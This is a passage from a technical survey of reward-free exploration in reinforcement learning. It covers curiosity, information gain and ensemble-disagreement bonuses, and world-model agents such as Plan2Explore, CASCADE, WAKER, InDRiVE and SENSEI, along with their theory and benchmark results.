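*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that helps explain this result. The environment must satisfy much the same conditions, but the policy can be random and the agent needs to do well only on average. For example, if each goal involves 10,000 attempts and the agent's average shortfall is 2% of the best success rate, the recovered probabilities are off by about 0.05 or less on average. The average covers a separate goal for every combination of state, action, next state and threshold k. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 attempts per goal, there are about a billion goals.

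Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the full state. These agents bet on whether a sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. If two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent that remembers them as the same must get at least one wrong, so an agent that performs well must remember them differently. Simple bets reveal only whether the agent considers an outcome more likely than not, but bets against lotteries with known odds can reveal the probability it assigns. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues in the same two directions.

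Nayebi stresses that the result depends on the agent's goals. An agent need not distinguish situations that its goals never test, so competence at a few similar tasks implies only a partial model. The theorems show only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and the agent might not use that model for planning. They also leave open how the agent should collect its data.

Richens and colleagues point out that when two parts of the state change together, even a perfect model of the transitions usually does not show which one influences the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it may need that knowledge if someone changes the environment.

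### Mixing reward with uncertainty

An agent can also pursue its task and explore more widely at the same time. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, introduced an algorithm called COMBRL for systems that change continuously, such as moving robots. At each moment it scores a state and action by

(reward + λ · model uncertainty) / (1 + λ),

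and it looks for the policy with the highest total score according to its current model. In the larger experiments, the uncertainty is the disagreement among five neural networks, a practical substitute for information gain. With λ = 0 the agent cares only about the task, and as λ grows without limit it ignores the task and explores only to improve the model.

For the second case, Iten and colleagues proved that the uncertainty left along any policy's path shrinks at a rate of √(I³/N) over N episodes, where I measures how complex the system is to learn. I can grow with N, so the result is useful only for systems where I grows slowly. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and reliable uncertainty estimates, and the reliability of those estimates is hard to ensure with neural networks.

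They then tested each agent's model on the task it had explored for and on a second task, which the agent had to plan for without further practice. The second task was usually the opposite of the first, such as running backwards instead of forwards, or pushing an object away from a target instead of towards it. A finite λ generally gave the best results on the first task, especially where rewards were rare. The version that ignored the reward did best on the second task in all seven comparisons.

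Opposed tasks are a severe test for an agent that explores for one task, because much of its data comes from the wrong part of the environment for the other. The gap might be smaller for tasks that have more in common. In four of the environments, Iten and colleagues also varied λ and found that moderate values improved performance on the unseen task while keeping it strong on the original one, but large values could harm performance on the original. The best value was hard to guess, since they chose values from 0.17 for reaching a target to 50 for driving a car up a hill across the seven comparisons.

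## Curiosity, novelty and information gain as substitutes for reward

COMBRL's uncertainty term is an intrinsic reward, and an agent with a very large λ pursues only that reward. The exploration algorithms in the theory sections computed their bonuses from visit counts or a known feature map. An agent with a camera and a neural network usually has neither, so researchers have tried many other bonuses that might lead it to useful experience.

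A common test is to put a television showing random static in the environment. Suppose the screen has 100 pixels, and in every frame each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. No frame helps to predict the next, so a good explorer should soon stop watching.

### Prediction error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, recounts an earlier design that rewards the agent whenever its world model makes a wrong prediction. In its simplest form the reward is

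r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²,

the squared difference between the predicted next state f(s, a) and the real one. As the model learns, the reward falls, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on.

Schmidhuber also points out that this design is flawed because the prediction error never goes away where the environment is random. The best prediction for static is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 25 per frame, however long the agent watches. A corridor that the model has learned gives almost no error, so the agent gets the most reward by staying at the screen.

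Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, credit the television example to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber and add one of their own, leaves moving in a breeze. Their remedy was to predict a set of features φ instead of pixels:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. A network learns the features by working out which action the agent took from the states before and after it. Leaves reveal nothing about the agent's action, so the network has no reason to encode them.

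The same training can leave out things that matter. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include whatever can affect the agent, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, but the vehicle's movements may reveal as little about the agent's action as the leaves do. The remedy also fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV. The picture then depends on the agent's action, so training favors features that encode it, but each new picture is still unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness and notes that later experiments confirmed it.

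### The television experiment

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended. The study compared several kinds of features, including those of Pathak and colleagues and the outputs of a fixed random network.

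The agents scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games with action-based features and in 70% with random features. They learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty leads to progress because designers lay out their games that way. In a few games, such as Atlantis, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Because these scores measure behavior, they are only indirect evidence of an accurate model.

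For the television test, Burda and colleagues used a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

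The agents in this test had a goal reward as well as curiosity, so once they had found the goal they had a reason to leave the television, which a reward-free explorer would lack. Burda and colleagues also note that the environment need not be truly random to cause this problem. Predictable events will look random to an agent if its model is too simple or if it cannot see everything that matters.

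### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's solution in 1991 was to reward improvement in the model instead of error:

r = error before learning − error after learning.

A curiosity reward can be defined as the drop in a model's prediction error after learning. If the error on static is 25 both before and after learning, the reward is zero. Schmidhuber tested a version of this idea in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

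Measuring progress is harder with large neural networks, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this predicted error minus the logarithm of the model's actual error after the update. They prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model has gained. The reward can exceed this bound, so a high reward does not guarantee that the model has learned a lot.

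In a test with images of handwritten digits, one curiosity reward fell to zero for both predictable and random transitions after about 150 training steps. The reward from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which subtracts estimated noise from prediction error, took about 400 steps and was higher for one kind of transition than the other until then.

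An agent rewarded for learning progress may stop exploring something learnable before its model starts to improve. If the model needs a thousand examples of a mechanism before its predictions improve at all, the agent gets no reward for the first few hundred and may give up.

### Novelty

Another approach rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest version is a visit-counting bonus like those in the theory sections, such as 1/√n after n visits to a state. This works only if the states fit in a table.

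Pseudo-count methods replace a table of visit counts with a model of how likely each state is, given past visits. Other methods store features of past states and reward the agent according to the distance from a new state to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. This distance is large in sparsely visited regions.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced a method that needs no stored states. One network, f, has random weights that never change. A second, f̂, learns to copy the first network's output on the states the agent visits. The reward is

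r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

which should be small for familiar states and larger for unfamiliar ones. The second network doesn't have to predict the future, so random transitions alone cannot keep its error high.

But each frame of television static is a new picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a 3D maze where the agent carried a television it could watch at any moment, and watching it brought the highest intrinsic rewards. The reward can also disappear for states the agent has never visited, if the second network learns to copy the first one everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading as a serious drawback, along with the method's dependence on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target outputs from a normal distribution to make it possible to analyse how the reward shrinks.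 The analysis treats different states as independent, which the paper acknowledges may not be true of neural networks.

These bonuses depend only on which states the agent visits, so it can collect them by walking through every room without touching any of the controls. Jin and colleagues' explorer avoids this by taking a random action whenever it reaches its target state.

### Information gain

Information gain measures learning directly. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way to value an experiment, and David MacKay applied it to choosing training data in 1992. In 1994 Cohn adapted a related idea, optimal experiment design, to exploration by choosing the examples expected to most reduce the variance of a model's predictions.

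Suppose the agent has a probability for each possible model of the environment. The information gain from an action is the expected reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of these probabilities once the agent sees the outcome. An equivalent formula is often easier to calculate:

gain = (entropy of the predicted outcome) − (average entropy of the outcome if the true model were known).

The first term is the expected surprise, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. The second is the part of that surprise due to chance, which learning cannot remove.

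If the agent knows that a coin is fair, each flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the true model would not help the agent predict the flip, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero. The agent learns nothing from the flips, even though each one is as surprising as the last.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It still expects heads half the time, so the first term is again 1 bit. But many of the possible coins are predictable, and their average entropy is only 0.72 bits, so the first flip yields about 0.28 bits of information. If it comes up heads, the agent's probability of heads rises to two thirds, and the second flip yields 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 bits. The third yields about 0.15 bits on average. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next flip still brings 1 bit of surprise but only 0.007 bits of information.

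The television is equivalent to 100 such coins, one per pixel. An agent that has to learn each pixel's bias gains 28 bits from the first frame, so at first it has a good reason to watch. After 100 frames, it gains only about 0.7 bits from each new frame and should explore something else.

Calculating the exact probability of every possible model is intractable for a neural network. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it by keeping a normal distribution for each of the network's weights. The reward measures how far these distributions move when the agent learns from a new observation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distributions to the new ones. VIME adds this to a task reward. In tasks where reward was very rare, it did much better than adding random noise to the actions, which almost never reached the goal.

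### Why disagreement approximates information gain

A cheaper substitute is to train several networks on the agent's experience and reward it where their predictions differ:

r = variance of f₁(s, a), …, f_M(s, a).

This is the Disagreement method that did well in the GFA-RFE tests, and Plan2Explore uses the same signal. MAX, which Pranav Shyam and colleagues published in 2019, compares whole probability distributions instead of single predictions.

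Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, set out how disagreement is related to information gain. Treat the M networks as the only possible models, all equally likely, and suppose that each predicts the next state with the same amount of Gaussian noise. The entropy that would remain if we knew the right network is then constant, so the gain depends only on how spread out the combined prediction is. For a single number, replacing the combined prediction with a normal distribution of the same variance gives

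gain ≈ ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²),

where V is the variance between the networks' predictions and σ² is the noise. When V is small, this is nearly proportional to V, so disagreement ranks actions in the same order.

The approximation overestimates the information gain when V is large. Learning which of M networks is right yields at most log₂ M bits, or 2.3 bits for five networks, but the formula gives 3.3 bits when V is 100 times the noise.

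### When disagreement fails

An agent that seeks disagreement between networks can mistake noise for ignorance. Suppose each network has learned from its own sample of n frames of television static. Their estimates of a pixel's average differ with a variance of 0.25/n, which adds up to 25/n over a screen of 100 pixels. The agent could instead try an untested switch, which half the networks predict will turn on a one-pixel lamp. Those predictions have a variance of 0.25, so the agent prefers the television for the first 100 frames. This is close to the right answer, since exact information gain would favour the switch after about 70 frames.

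But if white pixels on the screen have a value of 10 instead of 1, the disagreement about the static is 100 times as large, although there is no more to learn. The television then produces the most disagreement for the first 10,000 frames. Dividing the disagreement by the noise would correct this only if the noise were estimated separately for each part of the environment. Joseph and colleagues use one estimate for the whole environment.

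The evidence that ensemble methods resist noise is mixed. Joseph and colleagues describe these methods as immune to the television by construction. In their three puzzle environments with a noise source, the ensemble agents kept solving puzzles, while agents using prediction error, nearest-neighbour distance or random network distillation almost never did. Hou and colleagues got a less favourable result in MountainCar, where an agent drives a car in a valley. After they added a noisy action, the ensemble agent's coverage of positions and speeds fell from 91% to 61%, while their own learning-progress agent's fell from 77% to 67%. Part of each drop may have occurred because the noisy action also froze the car, which would have wasted many moves even for an agent indifferent to noise.

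Networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Five networks trained only on solid walls will probably all predict that the next wall is solid, even if it contains a hidden door. If they do, their disagreement is zero, so the agent has no incentive to push the wall. Adding more networks will not help if they share the same design and training data.

*The agent's hypotheses may not include the truth.* Suppose a coin always alternates between heads and tails, but the agent assumes that flips are independent. After 100 flips it has seen 50 of each, as in the earlier example, and expects to gain only 0.007 bits from the next flip. It will leave, having mistaken a perfectly predictable coin for a fair one. Exact information gain has this problem too. MacKay warned in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that all the criteria he discussed assume the set of hypotheses is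 correct, and that this may be their main weakness. An agent that sought plain prediction error would stay at the coin, but it would also stay at the static.

### Counting the same discovery only once

Plain disagreement pays in full for every uncertain step of a planned route, even when all the steps would answer the same question. Joseph and colleagues introduced conditional information gain (CIG) to correct this. The reward at step t of an imagined route is

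r_t = log(K_tt + c − k_tᵀ K̃⁻¹ k_t).

Here K_tt is the disagreement at step t and c is the noise term. The vector k_t measures how similar the pattern of disagreement at step t is to the patterns at earlier steps, and K̃ holds the corresponding values among the earlier steps, with c added to its diagonal. The subtracted part is what the earlier steps would already have revealed.

Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps and c is 0.1. The reward for the first step is log 1.1, or about 0.10 in natural logarithms. If the networks disagree in exactly the same way at the second step, its reward is log 0.19, or about −1.66. If the two disagreements are unrelated, its reward is 0.10 again. If the reward were simply the disagreement, it would be 1 for each step in both cases.

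Joseph and colleagues compared seven signals on 12 tasks, including puzzles, a four-legged robot in a maze and object manipulation. CIG had the best overall score. In one puzzle with many rooms, it succeeded about ten times as often as plain disagreement, which used the same ensemble. But in another puzzle without a noise source, nearest-neighbour novelty led to about twice as many successes as CIG.

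The scores measured what the agents reached while exploring, so they do not show whether the models were better for later tasks. When Keller and colleagues tested adaptation to new tasks, plain disagreement did better than CIG on average.

### Control over outcomes

The last family of signals rewards the agent for having influence. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the next state:

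empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′),

where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action and I is the mutual information, in bits. In a hall with four doors to different rooms, empowerment is 2 bits. Static that plays whatever the agent does contributes nothing. If all ten buttons on a remote control bring up random pictures, choosing between them contributes nothing either, but if they reliably select ten different channels, the choice is worth 3.3 bits.

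Unlike the other signals, empowerment does not shrink as the agent learns. An agent that already knows where all four doors lead still gets the full reward for standing in the hall. One of the variants that Keller and colleagues tested therefore rewards increases in estimated empowerment.

Skill discovery applies the same idea to longer behaviours. The agent draws a skill z at random and acts, and a classifier q tries to identify the skill from the states that result. A typical reward is

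r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With 50 equally likely skills, an agent's maximum reward is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A robot could reach this maximum by standing still in 50 recognisable postures, but its model would then contain very little information about walking.

### What the signals leave unlearned

The table compares how strongly each signal attracts the agent to the static and to a room it has never entered but whose behaviour its model already predicts correctly.

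| Signal | Static, after long viewing | Predictable but unvisited room |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Strongly | Not at all |
| Learning progress | Not at all | Not at all |
| Novelty | Usually strongly | Strongly, if the room looks new |
| Information gain | Hardly at all | Not at all, if the agent is certain |
| Ensemble disagreement | Hardly at all, in the end | Not at all, if the networks agree |
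| Empowerment | Not at all | Depends on how much control it offers |

Skipping the room does no harm as long as the model is right about it. But the agent cannot distinguish this case from the case of the hidden door, where the networks also agree but are wrong. The stored data will also contain nothing about the room, which could matter if someone later trains a different model on them.

Another limitation of information gain is that it gives every bit the same value. A building might have 1,000 switches next to each other, each of which may or may not work, and a lever 50 steps away that determines which of two exits is open. Each switch is worth 1 bit, and so is the lever. An explorer with 1,000 steps gains the most information by trying the switches and never reaching the lever. If it later has to leave the building, it must guess which exit to use.

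In the 1990s Paass and Kindermann objected that most methods for choosing data treated all of a model's parameters as equally important, regardless of how the model would be used. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, measure information about future predictions instead of parameters. This helps if the agent knows which situations it will have to make predictions about, but a reward-free explorer may not know this.

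Exact information gain agrees with the theory in a simple setting, a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The gain from one observation is ½ log₂(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) bits, where Λ is the same matrix that Wang and colleagues use for linear MDPs. In the earlier example, with 99 visits in one direction and none in the other, the gain is 0.007 bits for the familiar direction and 0.5 bits for the new one. The uncertainty bonus used by Wang and colleagues also ranks the new direction higher.

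With deep networks, the agent can only estimate its uncertainty, and there is no proof that its policy will reach the states where that estimate is high. Jin and colleagues' explorer would try the lever without estimating how informative that would be, because its data must cover every action in every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching.

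## Plan2Explore and its successors, where the task is named after exploration

Jin and colleagues proved their theorem for environments that fit in a table. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, tried separating exploration from planning in the same way on simulated robots, which their agent, Plan2Explore, sees only as images. Plan2Explore explores by seeking out ensemble disagreement. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, credit it as the first to show that a world model learned without rewards can be used for new tasks zero-shot.

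The evidence for Plan2Explore and its successors comes from scores on tasks that researchers chose. How well those scores support claims about "any task" depends on the number of tasks and how closely they resembled what the agent did while exploring.

### How Plan2Explore works

Plan2Explore begins with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on all its data so far. An encoder turns each 64 × 64 image into a list of features. A recurrent network combines these with earlier images and actions into a compact "latent state", and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The model must also be able to redraw the image from the latent state, which stops it from discarding too much.
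2. It trains five small networks to predict the next image's features from the latent state and the action. Their disagreement is the exploration reward.
3. It trains an exploration policy inside the world model. Starting from latent states in the stored data, the model imagines what would happen next, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to as much disagreement as possible over the steps ahead.
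4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

Step 3 is where Plan2Explore differs most from earlier curious agents, which measured how surprising a state was only after reaching it. By then the model had started to learn about that state, so the agent kept seeking states that used to be surprising. Plan2Explore can estimate how much its models disagree about a state it has only imagined, so it can seek out states it has never visited.

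Once the task is specified, its reward function labels the stored data, and another network learns to predict the reward from the latent state. A new policy then learns the task entirely in imagination. The agent sees rewards only for situations it has already recorded, as in the harder setting that Zhang and colleagues studied. If no recorded episode comes near the goal, the reward network has no examples from which to learn it.

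### Scores with and without the reward

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, each with a maximum score of 1,000. They compared it with other exploration methods and with Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy in the same way but receives the task reward from the start.

In the zero-shot test, each agent had 3.5 million steps of experience. The few-shot test covered eight of the tasks. In that test, the explorers had 1 million steps without a reward and then 150,000 steps of practice, while Dreamer had 1.15 million steps on the task. The table shows average scores.

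| Agent | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, which knew the task | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without practice and 92% with it. A version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience averaged 259 in the few-shot test, which suggests that planning further ahead helps.

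Results varied a lot between tasks. Plan2Explore was the best reward-free explorer on ten of the 20 tasks, prediction-error curiosity on six and random actions on four. Half of Plan2Explore's lead over curiosity in the zero-shot average comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and curiosity scored 57.

Its worst results compared with Dreamer were on making a four-legged robot walk (183 against 921) and on Reacher Hard, in which an arm has to touch a small target (67 against 438). It also scored only 331 for making a two-legged walker stand, against Dreamer's 656. The low standing score is strange because walking, on which it scored 911, also requires the walker to stay upright. Dreamer also did worse at standing than at walking, so exploration may not be the cause.

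On the harder version of a task in which a robot finger turns an object, an agent trained on data from random actions scored 464, compared with 271 for Plan2Explore and 436 for Dreamer. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer on two tasks, spinning the same object and making a one-legged robot hop. So an agent that knows the reward, as Dreamer does, does not always collect better data, at least with these learning methods.

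The 20 tasks use ten simulated bodies, with one to four tasks for each body, so they test whether the method works in many environments more than whether one model can serve many goals.

A smaller experiment tested the second question more directly. Sekar and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah three tasks besides the standard one of running forward: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer, using data collected while learning to run forward, did about as well on the new tasks as an agent using random data. Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer on all three. In this experiment, "any task" meant these four, which all reward speed or rotation in some direction.

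### Many explorers, few visits

Plan2Explore keeps retraining its exploration policy as data come in. A company with a fleet of robots might prefer to send them all out with fixed policies, collect a large batch of data and retrain only occasionally. Xu and colleagues studied exploration under this restriction.

Suppose there are two unexplored rooms and the model is slightly more uncertain about the first. If ten robots train separately to seek uncertainty, they may all go to the first room, and ten visits may reveal little more than one. Xu and colleagues designed a method called CASCADE to spread the robots out. It puts the explorers in a fixed order and gives each one the objective

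λ · (distance from earlier explorers) + (1 − λ) · (ensemble disagreement).

CASCADE measures the distance by imagining episodes for each explorer and averaging the squared distances between their final latent states. The parameter λ sets how much this variety matters. If the objective were the exact information gained by the whole group, choosing explorers one after another would achieve at least 63% of the best possible total. This guarantee does not apply to CASCADE because the distance is only a practical substitute for that information.

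In two sets of grid mazes, CASCADE collected data over five deployments of 200,000 steps each. A planner using the resulting model then reached the goal nearly 100% of the time. Random exploration covered a large share of the positions but led to no successes, because the planner had to learn the reward from the same data and too few of the recorded episodes reached the goal.

Each maze had one task. The next test used four Atari games, each with the single task of scoring points. CASCADE did best in all four games after 15 deployments, although in Frostbite and Hero every method's average was within about 10% of the others.

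In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, CASCADE had 20 deployments of 50,000 steps each. While exploring, it performed 16 of the game's 22 listed skills at least occasionally, more than any other method Xu and colleagues ran under the same restriction. Because the skills were counted during exploration, the result does not test what its model could do later.

Only the two-legged walker had several tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping. The agents started with 200,000 steps of data recorded from a random, mediocre or expert policy, and then had 14 deployments. CASCADE had the best average, but its normalised score was only about 0.4, and Xu and colleagues describe its policies as far from optimal. Starting with the mediocre policy's data led to the best results. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because that data was more varied than the expert's.

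### Free play with objects

An agent can also explore more efficiently if its model has the right structure. A robot arm over a table of blocks can spend hours waving in empty space, because those movements may still be hard for a new model to predict. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) uses a model whose structure represents objects separately.

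CEE-US uses an ensemble of graph neural networks. Each network estimates how any two objects affect each other, then combines these effects to predict how each object will move. The same networks handle every object, so what the agent learns by pushing one block also improves its predictions for the others. The model can also handle more or fewer objects than it was trained on.

CEE-US chooses actions with a planner instead of an exploration policy. At every step, the planner tries out many sequences of actions in the model, improves the most promising ones, carries out the first action and plans again. It maximizes disagreement during free play and the task's reward when given a task, and neither the model nor the planner needs any more training.

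In one environment, a CEE-US agent slid around a flat area containing four objects. After 100 rounds of free play, it could bring 70% of the objects to a chosen place, compared with 8% for a version with ordinary neural networks. After 250 rounds, the two performed about equally, at 91% and 90%. The object structure therefore reduced the data needed here but did not improve the final result. With three or five objects, CEE-US reached 93%, while the ordinary networks could not accept a different number of objects.

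In the other environment, a simulated robot arm played with blocks. It began moving them regularly after eight rounds of 2,000 steps, was picking them up after about 30 rounds, and was often throwing and flipping them after 50. Three standard curiosity methods rarely touched the blocks even after 300 rounds. After about six and a half hours of simulated play, CEE-US could perform four tasks zero-shot: stacking blocks, throwing them, flipping them and carrying them to a chosen place. Stacking succeeded only if every block was in the tower or, in one variant, if four blocks made two towers.

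All these tasks took place in the environment where the agent had played, and all involved moving objects, which the model's structure had encouraged the agent to practise. The agent also received exact positions and velocities instead of images. Sancaktar and colleagues note that the planner looks only a short way ahead, so tasks such as throwing need a reward that guides it along the way.

### Choosing which environment to explore

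The agents described so far each explored the kind of environment in which they would later be tested. A walking robot may have to cope with many kinds of ground and may need much more data for steep slopes than for flat floors. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) let the agent choose its environment as well as its actions.

They aim to keep the largest regret small, where regret is the gap between the best possible value in an environment and the value of the policy that the agent derives from its model. They first prove that, for any environment and any reward function between 0 and 1,

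regret ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)²] · (E_best + E_model).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. E_best is the model's average error at the states and actions visited by the truly best policy, and E_model is its average error at those visited by the policy that looks best in the model. Both errors matter, as in Jin and colleagues' proof. Each is a total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1.

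The explorer cannot calculate either error in advance, because both policies depend on the reward. But suppose an exploration policy could find the largest average error that any policy can encounter, E_max. Both of the other errors are then at most E_max, so

regret ≤ [4γ / (1 − γ)²] · E_max

for every reward function. If the model's E_max is small in every environment, the regret is small for every combination of environment and task. An explorer should therefore collect more data wherever the model is worst.

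This bound gives a good reason for the method but only a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600, while regret cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when E_max is below about 0.25%. The proof also assumes that the latent state keeps all the relevant information from the images and that the agent can find the best policy within its model.

WAKER estimates the world model's error in each environment from ensemble disagreement. It picks an environment at random 20% of the time and otherwise favours those with the highest estimates. Plan2Explore then chooses the actions in that environment.

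Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER on 14 tasks. Some involved walking or hopping robots on randomly generated terrain, and others involved pushing coloured blocks into place in arenas of different sizes. They scored each policy on 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Random choice of environment | WAKER | Hardest environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
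| Sort blocks | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Sort blocks with a car | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Walk on rough terrain | 749 | 818 | 543 |
| Hop on rough terrain | 279 | 342 | 223 |

WAKER did better than choosing environments at random on 13 of the 14 tasks. Training only in the hardest environment gave poor results on most tasks, as the theory would suggest, since it leaves large errors in the others. WAKER also needed a good way of choosing actions. When the agent acted at random, WAKER's score for sorting blocks fell from 0.71 to 0.007.

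WAKER also helped in most of the environments outside the training range. With one more block than the agent had seen in training, it raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.53, but it did not help the hopping robot on stairs. These tests come closer than the others to meeting Warrier and colleagues' demand that a model be useful after the environment changes, although the changes were modest. The bound covers every reward function, but the experiments tested only three to five reward functions for each type of environment.

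### Learning to drive without a reward

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) applied the method to driving in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The agent explored one town for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving, with disagreement among eight networks as its only reward. It saw a simplified view of the road with each type of object in its own colour, and it could steer and accelerate but not brake.

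They then ran the exploration policy unchanged on fixed routes. It completed 75.7% of its runs in the first town and 73.2% in a second, unseen town. Policies that explored with prediction error or random network distillation completed 48.6% and 55.8% in the second town.

Khanzada and Kwon call this zero-shot transfer, but unlike in Plan2Explore's test, the agent received no reward function and derived no new policy from its model. The result shows that seeking disagreement produced decent driving. The simulation's rules probably contributed a lot to this. During exploration, an episode ended if the car hit something, left the road, drove the wrong way or crossed a lane marking. An agent seeking future disagreement has an incentive to avoid all of these, just as Burda and colleagues' agents learned to stay alive in Atari games. The test counted the same events as failures. The agent also had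 no information about the route, so its success on routes with turns is not evidence that it could navigate.

In a second test, InDRiVE's agent trained on a task reward for 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, while its world model stayed fixed. Its success rate at avoiding collisions in the new town was 94.8%, against 88.4% for a DreamerV3 agent that had trained on the task reward for 510,000 steps. At following lanes there, InDRiVE succeeded 93.7% of the time and DreamerV3 89.0%, but random network distillation did slightly better than both, at 95.0%. In the original town, DreamerV3 followed lanes perfectly and InDRiVE succeeded 97.6% of the time. Exploring without a reward therefore seems to have helped mainly when the town changed.

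Here "any task" meant two very similar tasks. Their rewards added up the same six components, such as progress, speed and collisions, with different weights.

*Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers many more tasks, 72 across six kinds of robot body. It trains a world model on existing recordings that have no rewards and need not come from experts. The agent then practises each task, reusing relevant recordings as it learns. It scored about 35% higher overall than widely used methods that learn from scratch. This is good evidence that reward-free data can speed up learning on many tasks, but the agent did not collect the data by exploring, and the test was not zero-shot.

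### Asking a language model what is interesting

Curiosity was the strongest type of intrinsic reward for zero-shot control in the 2026 comparison by Keller and colleagues, but it does not favour discoveries that are likely to be useful. A robot at a desk could learn a great deal about how its arm swings before it opened a drawer. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since an agent cannot know that something is interesting until it has tried it. To solve this, *SENSEI* uses GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, as a source of human judgement.

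SENSEI first collects images by running Plan2Explore. GPT-4 looks at pairs of these images and chooses the more interesting one in each pair. A smaller network learns to give every image a score that matches these choices, and the agent's world model learns to predict the score, so the agent can judge situations it has only imagined. The exploration reward is

interest + β · disagreement.

The weight β is small when the interest score is below a moving threshold and larger when it is above. The agent therefore goes to an interesting place first and then tries new things there.

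In MiniHack, a dungeon game, SENSEI picked up keys and opened locked doors more often than Plan2Explore did. The disagreement term was essential. In one dungeon, an agent that pursued only interest carried the key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there with a key scored highly and opening the chest would have ended the episode. On a simulated desk, SENSEI handled most objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched its arm.

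SENSEI's world models also helped an agent learn two MiniHack tasks faster, while Plan2Explore's models did not consistently do better than starting from scratch. However, SENSEI needed an extra 500,000 steps of Plan2Explore data before its own exploration could begin. The agent trained on each task with its reward, so this was not a zero-shot test.

Whether SENSEI is still task-agnostic depends on what counts as using the task. GPT-4 received a description of the environment but no task or reward, so the method fits the usual definition. In the desk environment, SENSEI worked about as well when GPT-4 wrote the description from a picture. But the moments that scored highest in MiniHack, such as picking up the key and bringing it to the door, are also steps of the test tasks. People designed those dungeons around keys, and GPT-4 learned what keys are for from human writing.

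Sancaktar and colleagues openly defend this kind of bias, arguing that the tasks people set for a robot at a desk will probably involve the objects and the drawer. If they are right, SENSEI is like an explorer in the linear control problem that has a rough estimate of how likely each task is and collects its data accordingly. The 2022 object model rests on a weaker assumption of the same kind, that whatever matters will involve objects.

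This bet doesn't help if the task is a precise arm movement through empty space, which Plan2Explore may have practised more. Even on the desk, some of Plan2Explore's arm stretches happened to close the sliding cabinet or push a block off the table. Both tasks used to test SENSEI's world models required the agent to fetch a key and unlock something, so neither tested precise movement through empty space.

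## Twenty-four exploration objectives compared under one world model

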